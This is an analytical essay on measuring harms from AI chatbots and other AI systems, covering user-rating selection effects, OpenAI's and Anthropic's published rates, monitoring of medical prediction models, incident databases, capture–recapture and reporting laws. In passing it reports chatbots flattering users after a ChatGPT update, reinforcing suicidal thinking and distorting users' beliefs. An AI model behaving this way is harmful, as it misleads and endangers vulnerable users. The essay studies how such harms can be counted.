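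Selection could account for some of the difference in approval. Suppose users like 60% of conversations of every kind, and 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up. After a bad answer about code, 2% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, but after a bad conversation about a break-up only 1% do, because more of them close the app without rating it. Per 1,000 conversations, the coding ones would get 6 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 43%, and the break-up ones would get 6 and 4, or 60%. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, which makes this explanation less likely, but people may also react differently to good and bad conversations about the same subject.

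Another experiment in the study found a weaker preference. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude produce 32 answers to each. They then selected the answers scored highest by a preference model, a system trained partly on human judgments to score responses. This selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The test did not depend on who chose to click a button, but its prompts were artificial and its grader was inconsistent.

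### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI reports rates for users as well as for messages. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.15% is around 1.2 million people. Because the categories overlap, adding them would count some people twice.

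Having both rates makes it possible to ask how concentrated the signs are. If both cover the same week:

message rate / user rate = share of affected users' messages that show signs × (messages per affected user / messages per average user)

For emotional attachment, the left-hand side is 0.03% / 0.15%, or 0.2. If affected users send an average number of messages, one in five of their messages shows signs of attachment. If they send four times the average number, one in twenty of their messages does. The published figures fit both cases, so they do not show whether a typical affected user is preoccupied with the relationship or mentions it occasionally.

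The same calculation would not work for suicide because OpenAI's user rate counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message rate of 0.05% also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT partly on difficult conversations it chose because they were likely to produce bad responses. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, its updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because of how OpenAI chose the conversations, the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails suicidal users in ordinary use.

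OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users and Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, so the two figures don't show that ChatGPT is twice as harmful. If every Claude user held ten conversations a week, the share of users with a harmful conversation could be anywhere from 0.076%, if all ten of each affected user's conversations were harmful, to 0.76%, if each harmful conversation involved a different user, and OpenAI's 0.15% falls within that range.

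Converting the units would not make the rates comparable. OpenAI's figures describe the state of the user, who may be suicidal however well ChatGPT responds, while Anthropic's figure describes conversations in which Claude may have distorted someone's beliefs. Definitions differ even for subjects that look similar. OpenAI looks for attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, while Sharma's scale rates reliance by whether someone can function without the AI. The companies also have different users and use different classifiers.

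Sharma's team published their classification prompts so that other providers could apply the same definitions. A fair comparison between providers would also need the same unit, time window and eligibility rules. OpenAI warns that its definitions and tools will change and that its later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

### Outcomes seen only for some patients

Providers also act on what their classifiers find. OpenAI, for example, now switches some sensitive conversations to safer models. If OpenAI assessed the original model only on the conversations that were not switched, it would be judging that model mostly on cases the classifier had missed or considered mild. Researchers have studied this problem in detail for medical AI. Dolin and colleagues note that outcomes in that field are often delayed, costly to obtain or unavailable.

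A hospital system called TREWS estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. When it gives a high score, doctors are more likely to prescribe antibiotics, which may prevent the shock and make a correct prediction look like a false alarm. Checking predictions only against patients who received standard care avoids this problem, but those patients mostly had low scores, so they are an unrepresentative sample. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) shows when a hospital can still use their data to check predictions.

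If half of 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 10%, the other half have a predicted risk of 50%, and both predictions are correct, then 300 patients, or 30%, would have the bad outcome without extra treatment. Suppose doctors treat 10% of the low-risk group and 80% of the high-risk group, leaving 450 and 100 patients untreated. The outcome occurs in 45 + 50 = 95 of these 550 patients, or 17%. This overall rate is far below 30%, but the rates within the two groups are still 10% and 50%. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring calibration, which is whether the outcome occurs as often as predicted among patients with the same predicted risk.

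This works under either of two conditions. The first is conditional exchangeability, meaning that among patients with the same score, doctors' decisions to treat are unrelated to how patients would have fared without treatment. It holds if doctors rely only on the score. If they also consider age or blood pressure, it can still hold when the hospital compares patients who also match on those factors.

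Doctors may also notice things that nobody records. Suppose the high-score group contains 250 patients with a true risk of 70% and 250 with a true risk of 30%. Doctors partly recognise the sicker patients and treat 90% of them, compared with 70% of the others. This leaves 25 sicker and 75 healthier patients untreated, and 40% of these 100 have the outcome. The prediction of 50% therefore looks too high, although it is correct for the whole group.

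Monitoring can still detect change under the second condition, time-constant selection bias. Under this condition, the gap between the untreated patients' rate and the rate everyone would have had without treatment stays the same over time at each score. Here the gap is 10 percentage points. If the true risk rose from 50% to 60% and the gap did not change, the observed rate would rise from 40% to 50%. The hospital would see the full increase, even though both observed rates were 10 points too low.

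The condition fails if doctors get better at recognising sick patients. If they treated 98% of the sicker patients and 62% of the others, they would still treat 80% of the group, but the observed rate would fall from 40% to 32%. The AI would seem less accurate than before, even though neither it nor the patients had changed. A hospital cannot verify either condition from its outcome data alone, because it never sees what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment.

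Another approach weights each untreated patient by one divided by the probability that such a patient goes untreated. If doctors treat 95% of patients with a certain score, each of the remaining 5% counts as 20 people. This fails when doctors trust the AI so much that almost nobody with a high score goes untreated, which violates positivity. In simulations, Feng's team made the AI's predictions deteriorate most for high-risk patients. When doctors' trust was high, the weighting method never detected the problem, even when given the true probabilities. The team's own method detected it, but generally took longer as trust increased.

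The team also applied their method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using a registry of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. They assumed conditional exchangeability, started monitoring in December 2019, and got an alarm in late 2020. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. If the new practice selected patients for reasons not reflected in the score, it could have violated the assumption and triggered the alarm without any change in patients' underlying risk.

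The reason outcomes are missing determines which performance measures remain unbiased. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model and hid some outcomes in different ways. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

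| Outcomes recorded | Sensitivity | Precision | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly cases that are hard to predict | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Correct |
| Mostly cases that are easy to predict | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | Correct |
| Negative cases twice as often as positive | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 | Predicted risks look too high |
| Positive cases twice as often as negative | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 | Predicted risks look too low |

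Calibration stays correct when selection depends only on the information used to produce the score, so it suits Feng's first condition. It fails when selection depends on the outcome, for example if harmed people were less likely to remain in the data.

Corbin and colleagues simulated the use of models that predict the results of three common laboratory tests. When a model predicts a result with high confidence, the doctor gets an alert advising against ordering the test. The easy cases then disappear from the data, leaving the hard ones for evaluating the model. A model's measured AUROC fell by up to 20% although its true accuracy had not changed, which could lead a hospital to abandon a useful tool.

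They propose withholding a small proportion of alerts at random. If the system withholds 5%, doctors order those tests as usual, and each result counts 20 times in the analysis. This recovered the true AUROC in every simulation, because the hospital itself had set the probability of selection and did not need to guess why doctors followed or ignored the alerts. Withholding fewer alerts makes the estimate less precise, since it uses fewer results with larger weights.

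Withholding an alert about a predictable laboratory test leads to an unnecessary blood sample, but withholding a sepsis alert could delay urgent treatment. A chatbot provider would face the same objection if it left a random group of suicidal users with a less safe model.

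## Which harms reach incident databases

The people who run incident databases learn about a harm only after somebody has noticed it, blamed an AI system for it and made it public. Unlike a company examining its own conversations, they have no list of conversations to choose from.

### An acute harm and a slow one

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a series of filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system and keep a record of it. Somebody then has to disclose that record, and the database has to capture the report. (The report must also fit the database's definition of an incident.)

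An acute harm can pass all five filters. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page lists the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon in April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene when he expressed intent. A family cannot overlook a death, and a chat history can give relatives a reason to suspect the chatbot and a record to show others. The parents made their allegation public, and the entry collects six reports. Even so, the entry's number, 1783, shows that editors created it after July, more than three months after the incident.

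Suppose a woman in Lisbon gradually comes to need a companion chatbot to sleep, and stops seeing her friends. No single event marks the harm, so she may not notice it. If she does, she may blame a recent break-up. Her chat history contains hundreds of friendly conversations and nothing that looks like an injury. She has little reason to contact a journalist, and if she describes her experience on a Portuguese forum, people who search English-language news will not find it.

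Because a case must pass every filter, the chances multiply. The percentages below are invented, and each applies to the cases that passed the filter before:

| Filter | Acute harm | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 10% |
| Attribution | 50% | 20% |
| Recording | 90% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 50% | 10% |
| Capture | 50% | 20% |
| All five | 10% | 0.02% |

If 100 acute harms and 100,000 slow ones occurred, the database would contain about 10 acute harms and 20 slow ones. Slow harm would look twice as common as acute harm when it was really a thousand times as common. Better editing could not fix this, because even a database that captured every disclosed case of slow harm would hold only 100 of the 100,000.

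Incident databases do sometimes record slow harms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many of the children went into foster care. Editors could not determine when the incident began or ended, or whether to record it as one incident or as one for each family. Some harms are even harder to record because they are spread so thinly across a society that nobody can observe them in any one person.

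### How the two main databases collect entries

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit reports, mostly news articles, and on editors to check them and group those about the same event. Its definition of an incident covers alleged harms and near misses, so an entry does not prove that an AI system caused harm. Mengesha's team found that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the 5,866 submissions it counted. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, and that the most prolific were current or former editors. Almost all the reports were in English.

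A few people's interests can shape the totals in an incident database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo prompted a search back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The search made the database more complete by preserving cases that the international press had ignored, but it also made the database's trends less reliable.

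By mid-November 2026, the highest entry number on the AI Incident Database front page was 1828, which is close to the number of incidents but may not match it exactly. Editors are adding entries faster. They logged 101 entry numbers from August to October 2025, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), and 210 from the start of August to mid-November 2026.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. Models then classify the individual articles, and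 each event gets the label most common among its articles.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September, an increase of roughly 25 a day. Many entries describe no harm. Of the nine at the top of the list dated 2 December, six were hazards, including a warning from Elon Musk that AI could cause human extinction.

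The monitor also splits single events into several entries. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. One entry dated 2 December 2026 concerns the settlement over pirated books that Anthropic agreed with authors in 2025. The OECD total is more than ten times that of the AI Incident Database, but the OECD hasn't necessarily found ten times as much harm.

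### What a rising count can mean

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

Doubling any one of these quantities doubles the count. Booth (2026), in *TIME*, cited rising totals from the AI Incident Database as a sign that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. The totals alone cannot show which quantity rose. They also keep changing because editors continue to add incidents from past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes. The latest year's total will therefore usually look too low at first.

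The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This measure adjusts for growth in AI news coverage but not for growth in AI use. More articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the figure even if AI caused just as much harm.

Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that self-driving cars are the one field where the denominator needed to calculate a rate of harm is largely available. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reported crashes per million miles, even though the number of reported crashes nearly doubled.

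The national mileage is partly guesswork. For 2025, the team divided the total distance announced by Waymo, the largest operator, by an estimate of Waymo's share of the industry. That estimate was the average of two figures, Waymo's 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. The share of crash reports is a poor guide to mileage, since it would equal the share of miles only if Waymo crashed as often per mile as its competitors. Using 49% alone gives a 2025 rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68% alone gives about 7.5. Both are lower than the 2024 rate, so the conclusion is the same with either figure.

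Elsewhere, the denominator needed to calculate a rate of harm is usually missing. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. In medicine there are several possible denominators. Suppose an AI system runs during 10,000 hospital stays and produces a million outputs, doctors respond to 40,000 of them, and 20 patients come to harm. The rate is 0.2% per stay, 0.05% per AI-assisted decision or 0.002% per output. Most hospitals can't count AI-assisted decisions because their records don't mark them.

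Deliberate harms are particularly hard to count because attackers do not announce their failures. Mengesha's team studied cyberattacks on large financial firms using reports by the telecoms company Verizon. In the latest report, about 96% of recorded security incidents at these firms were confirmed data breaches, probably because firms handle lesser attacks themselves and call in outside investigators only after losing data. The team concluded that the evidence could not establish a trend.

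### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

The paper's most detailed case concerns conversations in which people in the United States sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many times a year chatbots encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

An initial search of the AI Incident Database with a language model found two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 described individual cases, three described safety tests of chatbots, and three were composite entries, which cover a general pattern instead of a single event.

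The model also estimated how many instances of harm each entry represented. The total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of this apparent increase, which was at least 5,000-fold, came from two composite entries. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, which is not a count of people whom ChatGPT harmed. The other was based on a survey of harmful chatbot characters.

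A search of the OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and composite entries left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mengesha's team say these counts point in the same direction as their main estimate. But their procedure for the AI Incident Database requires at least three matches in each period before analysts draw any conclusion about a trend, and 2024 had two.

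The main estimate does not use incident reports. The team calculated it in three steps:

1. From ChatGPT's published user numbers and market share, they estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
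3. They multiplied these by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose by a factor of 1.67 while exposure tripled, so harm per exposure fell from 0.60 to 0.33. The paper calls this trend "mitigating", meaning more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful.

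The fall is weaker evidence than it appears. The team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share again. The 0.56 is therefore the improvement in OpenAI's test results, averaged over the year. Those tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the share of undesired replies in ordinary use could be much lower in both years. The team also counted an undesired reply as harm whether or not it affected the person who read it.

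The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. If they handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and had not improved, about 42% of replies would have been harmful that year instead of 33%, and harm per exposure would have fallen to 70% of its former level.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate their uncertainty by simulating many possible values of harm and exposure. They give 58.6% weight to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating", in which harm per exposure rises, and 31.6% to no classification. The simulation draws the errors in harm and exposure independently, but the team calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both equally and cancel out of the ratio of harm to exposure. An error in the share of bad replies would affect that ratio in full, so the percentages do not measure the main source of doubt.

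### What happens if reporting doubles

Mengesha's team trusts trends in reported harms more than the level in any one year, because a stable bias cancels out when two years are compared. This requires people to report the same share of harms in both years.

The case study's estimates can serve as a test. Suppose they are correct, and that one harmful conversation in 100,000 led to a report in 2024:

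| | 2024 | 2025, same reporting | 2025, doubled reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Reports | 24 | 40 | 80 |
| Reports per million relevant conversations | 6.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

If the reporting rate is stable, an analyst who has only the reports and the exposure correctly finds a 44% fall. If the reporting rate doubles, the same analyst finds an 11% rise and classifies the harm as escalating. Any increase in that rate by a factor of more than 1.8 would hide the improvement.

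Entries in the AI Incident Database suggest that reporting may have changed. Matching entries rose sixfold while estimated exposure tripled, so entries per conversation doubled. If the team's estimate of harm is right, a harmful conversation became 3.6 times as likely to produce an entry. For individual cases alone, which rose from two to six, the factor is 1.8. These counts are too small to establish a change, but they don't support the assumption that reporting was stable.

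### Methods from drug safety

Drug regulators have long had a similar problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, so regulators miss some and need to know how many. Researchers can measure this by finding every case in a defined group, for example by searching hospital records, and checking how many were reported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's 2006 review of 37 such studies found that in the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported.

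Survey research cited by Mengesha's team suggests that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. In 2025, the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency scam that often uses AI-generated media. If about one in 20 victims complained, there were about 1.24 million victims. But the surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and cover many small losses. People who have lost their savings may be more likely to complain. If 20% of them did, the estimate would fall to 310,000.

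Researchers could measure how often people report chatbot harms by asking a random sample of current and former users about specific experiences and whether they had told anyone. This would work better for a financial loss than for dependence, which people may not recognise in themselves.

Publicity can change reporting quickly. New Zealand had received 14 reports of side effects from a thyroid medicine in 30 years. After the manufacturer changed the tablet's inactive ingredients in 2007 and the press covered patients' complaints, the country received more than 1,400 in 18 months. In 2009, Kate Faasse and colleagues attributed much of the increase to the press coverage.

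A lawsuit about a chatbot could have a similar effect by prompting other families to examine old conversations and editors to search for earlier cases. Sorting entries by the date of the event, rather than the date they were added, helps to reveal this. In Atherton's May–July 2026 list, at least eight of the 11 entries about chatbots and self-harm, violence or related risks concern events from 2025 or earlier. An analyst who used the dates of entry would see a surge in 2026, although most of the events happened in previous years. Using event dates corrects the timing but does not correct for the extra attention that brought those cases to light.

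Drug regulators also use disproportionality analysis, which looks for a side effect that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = share of reports about drug A that mention the side effect / share of reports about other drugs that mention it

The method does not require knowing how many people use each chatbot. Suppose a database holds 200 reports about chatbot A, 10 of which concern self-harm, and 800 reports about other chatbots, 40 of which concern self-harm. Both shares are 5%, so the ratio between them is 1. If chatbot A had five times as many users, or its users were five times as likely to report every kind of problem, it would have 50 self-harm reports out of 1,000 and the ratio would still be 1.

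This is useful for AI because a product's fame strongly affects raw counts. At least eight of those 11 chatbot entries involve ChatGPT or the model behind it, but ChatGPT also has the most users, and journalists may be more likely to name it than a less familiar product.

However, publicity about one harm from one product does not cancel out. If news coverage tripled the self-harm reports about chatbot A and changed nothing else, self-harm would account for 30 of its 220 reports, or 13.6%, and the ratio would rise to 2.7. Regulators often treat a ratio of 2 as worth investigating, so this would be a false alarm. The method can also miss a real problem. If chatbot A caused ten times as much of every kind of harm as its competitors, each harm would make up the same share of its reports as of theirs, and the ratio would stay at 1. Dependence produces few reports about any product, so there may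 be too little data to calculate a ratio for it.

Disproportionality analysis is therefore better for choosing what to investigate than for estimating how common a harm is. Dai and colleagues describe an example involving COVID-19 vaccines. Doctors first noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and later analysis of reports to the US vaccine safety system showed that the added risk was concentrated in younger men.

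### Estimating the missing cases from two databases

Capture–recapture is a method for estimating how many cases no source has recorded. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later take a second catch. If half of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about half of all the fish in the lake. With two databases, the formula is:

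estimated total = cases in database 1 × cases in database 2 / cases in both

The formula assumes that appearing in one database doesn't change a case's chance of appearing in the other. This assumption fails when some harms are more visible than others.

Suppose there are 1,000 harms. Each database independently has a 50% chance of catching each of 100 visible harms, and a 1% chance of catching each of 900 quiet ones:

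| | Visible harms | Quiet harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Expected in database 1 | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| Expected in database 2 | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| Expected in both | 25 | 0.09 | 25.09 |

The estimated total is 59 × 59 / 25.09, or about 139 harms. Together the databases contain about 93 different harms, so the estimate implies that about 46 are missing, when the actual number is 907.

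It fails because nearly all the overlap comes from visible harms. Database 2 catches only 5.9% of all harms, but it catches 43% of those already in database 1, since most of these are visible. An analyst sees that 43% and concludes that database 2 has found almost half of everything. In general, if each harm has the same chance p of appearing in either database, but p varies from harm to harm, then:

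estimated total ≈ true total × (average of p)² / average of p²

The two averages on the right are equal only if p is the same for every harm. Any variation makes the estimate too low.

Separating the two types of harm would solve the problem in principle, because the formula is accurate within each type. For the quiet harms it gives 9 × 9 / 0.09 = 900. But with an expected overlap of 0.09, the databases would have no quiet harm in common about 91% of the time, and the formula would then require dividing by zero.

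The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor also share many of their sources, since both rely on the news, and Mengesha and colleagues expect substantial overlap between them. This overlap lowers the estimate further. Missed matches raise it. If the OECD monitor split some events into several entries and an analyst recognised only 20 of the 25 shared cases above, the estimate would rise from 139 to 174.

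Small numbers also make the estimated total sensitive to how many cases the databases share. In the self-harm study, the AI Incident Database had six individual cases for 2025 and the OECD monitor had three. The estimated total would be six if all three were also in the first database, but 18 if only one was.

A second source that finds cases in a different way would help show what the databases miss. Coroners investigate deaths whether or not a newspaper covers them, so comparing their files with press reports could show how many deaths journalists miss. The comparison would still miss people who became dependent on a chatbot and told nobody. Without stronger assumptions, the databases supply only a minimum count of harms, and methods for putting bounds on unreported harm start from that minimum.

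### Letting people report their own experiences

Dai and colleagues propose that people affected by an AI system should be able to report problems directly. An organisation would collect reports about a single system, look for patterns and act on any it found. Because relatives, patients and rejected loan applicants could report as well as users, the scheme could reach people who had stopped using the product or never used it.

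The proposal depends on looking for patterns across reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from analysing them together. The US vaccine reporting system, by contrast, exists to find side effects that people report unusually often.

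Dai and colleagues contrast two problems with ChatGPT in 2025. An April update made ChatGPT flatter users, and OpenAI withdrew it after users' posts about it spread. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation. Magazines ran features on these accounts, but OpenAI made no comparable response. The delusions were harder to fix, since no single update had caused them all. Dai and colleagues suggest that the format also mattered, because Reddit threads and magazine articles present individual stories, whereas many similar posts on Twitter looked like evidence of a general fault.

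A reporting scheme would mainly improve disclosure and capture. If it raised disclosure from 10% to 50% and capture from 20% to 100% in the earlier example of slow harm, recorded cases would rise from 20 to 500 out of 100,000. That is still one in 200, but 500 accounts might be enough to show that a problem exists and what it looks like. Detection and attribution would remain weak. People gave above-average ratings to conversations that may have distorted their beliefs, and they are unlikely to report a conversation they liked.

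Groups may also differ in how readily they report. One method that Dai's team discuss assumes a limit on this difference. Suppose one group of loan applicants reports discrimination at three times the rate of another. If the first group is at most twice as likely to report a given incident, it must experience discrimination at least 1.5 times as often. The conclusion depends on that limit, which the reports cannot confirm. Coordinated campaigns could also flood a reporting scheme with complaints.

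The usefulness of a reporting scheme also depends on who runs it. OpenAI could compare reports about ChatGPT with its own usage figures, but it could also keep the results private or ignore them. An independent charity could publish its findings, but it would lack the usage figures needed to calculate a rate of reported harm, and it might run out of money.

Companies have legal reasons to avoid recording harm. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that a detailed internal account of an AI failure could become evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but the public would not learn how many incidents occurred.

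Aviation offers a partial solution. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes a voluntary reporting system that the US aviation regulator handed over to NASA. People are more willing to admit mistakes to NASA because it does not regulate airlines and can keep reporters anonymous. Wei and Heim argue that a system designed for learning works badly if it is also used to punish, so governments may need a separate system for each purpose. They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, as the United States does for pesticides through farm workers, doctors, hospitals and poison centres. These sources could also provide the independent counts needed for capture–recapture.

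### What companies have to report by law

The European Union's AI Act contains two main reporting duties, both for serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 55 applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models.

Santoro, writing in April 2026, expected the incident reporting rules to take effect that August. The EU then passed the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Large numbers of reports under Article 73 are therefore unlikely before the end of 2027. The postponement does not affect the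 duty in Article 55, which has applied since August 2025.

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues note that both apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system. Neither requires the state to publish the reports it receives. California's law also creates a channel for the public to report incidents, according to Wei and Heim.

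Wei and Heim also list China and South Korea as having mandates. China's rules require companies to tell the government about illegal content and give users a way to report problems. In the United States, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "incident" and "hazard" and create a path towards federal reporting. McGregor thinks governments should begin with security incidents, because companies are less resistant to reporting them. That may be politically realistic, but it would add reports of a kind the databases already receive and do little to address slow psychological harm.

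The EU, California and New York laws are unlikely to produce a harm rate for dependence. A company would report a case only if it recognised the user's dependence, accepted that its product had contributed, and judged the case serious enough. The EU also has no mandate to combine or publish the reports that different authorities receive. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

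New reporting duties will also make it harder to compare incident counts over time. If companies begin reporting high-risk incidents in December 2027, the number on record will probably jump that month even if the systems are no more dangerous. Analysts could reduce this problem by recording which entries came from mandatory reports and continuing to count the others separately. They would also need to check that journalists and volunteers had not begun to rely on the official reports.

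## Harms that appear long after use

Incident reports and usage logs work best for harms that appear while a person is still using the system. Latency is the time between exposure and when a harm can be detected. The US National Academies divide this time into an induction period, which runs from first exposure to the start of a disease, and a latent period, which runs from the start of the disease until it can be detected. Researchers can seldom tell when a disease began, so they usually measure the two periods together.

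### Three reasons for a delay

Some harms develop only after long exposure. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, mainly affects people who breathed in large amounts of asbestos at work. According to *Asbestos*, a UK government overview, this scarring is common after ten years of breathing air with 5 to 20 fibres per millilitre.

Other harms can follow a brief exposure after a long wait. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, sometimes develops after very short contact with asbestos. It usually takes at least 10 years to appear, and about 30 in most cases. Among 1,353 Dutch patients in *Prognosis and prognostic factors of patients with mesothelioma*, the time since first exposure ranged from 19 to 78 years, with a median of 49. *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas* gives a rule for how the risk grows:

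yearly risk ∝ (years since first exposure − 10)²

By this rule, the risk 40 years after first exposure is nine times the risk at 20 years. A study that stopped after 20 years would miss most of the cases.

A harm can also begin before anyone notices it. X-rays can show asbestosis before the patient has symptoms, so regular screening would shorten its measured latency without changing the disease.

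The same three patterns could occur with AI. Loss of professional skill probably takes long exposure, because skills fade through lack of practice. It can also stay hidden while the tool is available. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a concern that AI could mask a trainee doctor's lack of skill until the AI was removed. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy studies, whose results conflict.

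Social withdrawal would also build up gradually, but the evidence covers short periods. The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for fourteen days supports a causal link, but it can't show whether years of use lead to lasting isolation.

A false belief can form in a single conversation and cause harm much later, for example if it leads someone to gradually abandon a medical treatment. The person may never report the belief because they think it is true. Sharma and colleagues found signs of adopted false beliefs in some Claude conversations, but could not tell how many of those beliefs became entrenched and how many faded within a day.

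### Who is still in the log

If the same share of users leaves every month, the share remaining is:

share remaining = (1 − monthly departure rate)^months

At 5% a month, 0.95^24 = 0.29, so only 29% of the people who started are still in the log when a harm with a 24-month latency appears. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Latency | 2% leave each month | 5% leave each month | 10% leave each month |
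|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 89% | 74% | 53% |
| 12 months | 78% | 54% | 28% |
| 24 months | 62% | 29% | 8% |
| 60 months | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |

Suppose 10,000 people try a chatbot, and their first month of use harms 2% of them in a way that appears two years later. If 2,920 people still use the chatbot by then, and the rest left for reasons unrelated to the harm, about 58 of the 200 people harmed will still be users. The rate among remaining users will still be 2%, but a company that divided its 58 cases by all 10,000 people who tried the chatbot would report 0.58%.

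A harm that has not yet begun cannot make anyone stop using a product, so who leaves may depend less on who is harmed than when a product upsets people immediately. The two could still be linked if, for example, lonely people both stayed longer and were more easily harmed. A harm that begins early but goes unnoticed can affect who leaves from the start. For example, someone with a new false belief about their family may talk to a chatbot more, long before anyone else notices the belief.

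If the harm requires 24 months of continuous use, fewer cases are missing from the log. The 71% of users who leave sooner don't use the system long enough to be harmed, so most people who are harmed are still users when the harm begins.

### Broken links between use and harm

Even when a user stays, the provider may be unable to connect a late harm with the use that caused it.

A person's early conversations may be deleted before a harm appears. If someone is harmed in month 24, the provider may know that they had an account in month one but not what they used it for. The provider could keep monthly counts of use without keeping the text, but the counts would not show which conversations contributed to the harm.

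Opening a new account resets a user's recorded length of use. Someone who moves from a personal account to one paid for by an employer looks like a new user, so a harm that took two years to develop may seem to have appeared in the first week. The old account looks like that of someone who simply stopped using the system.

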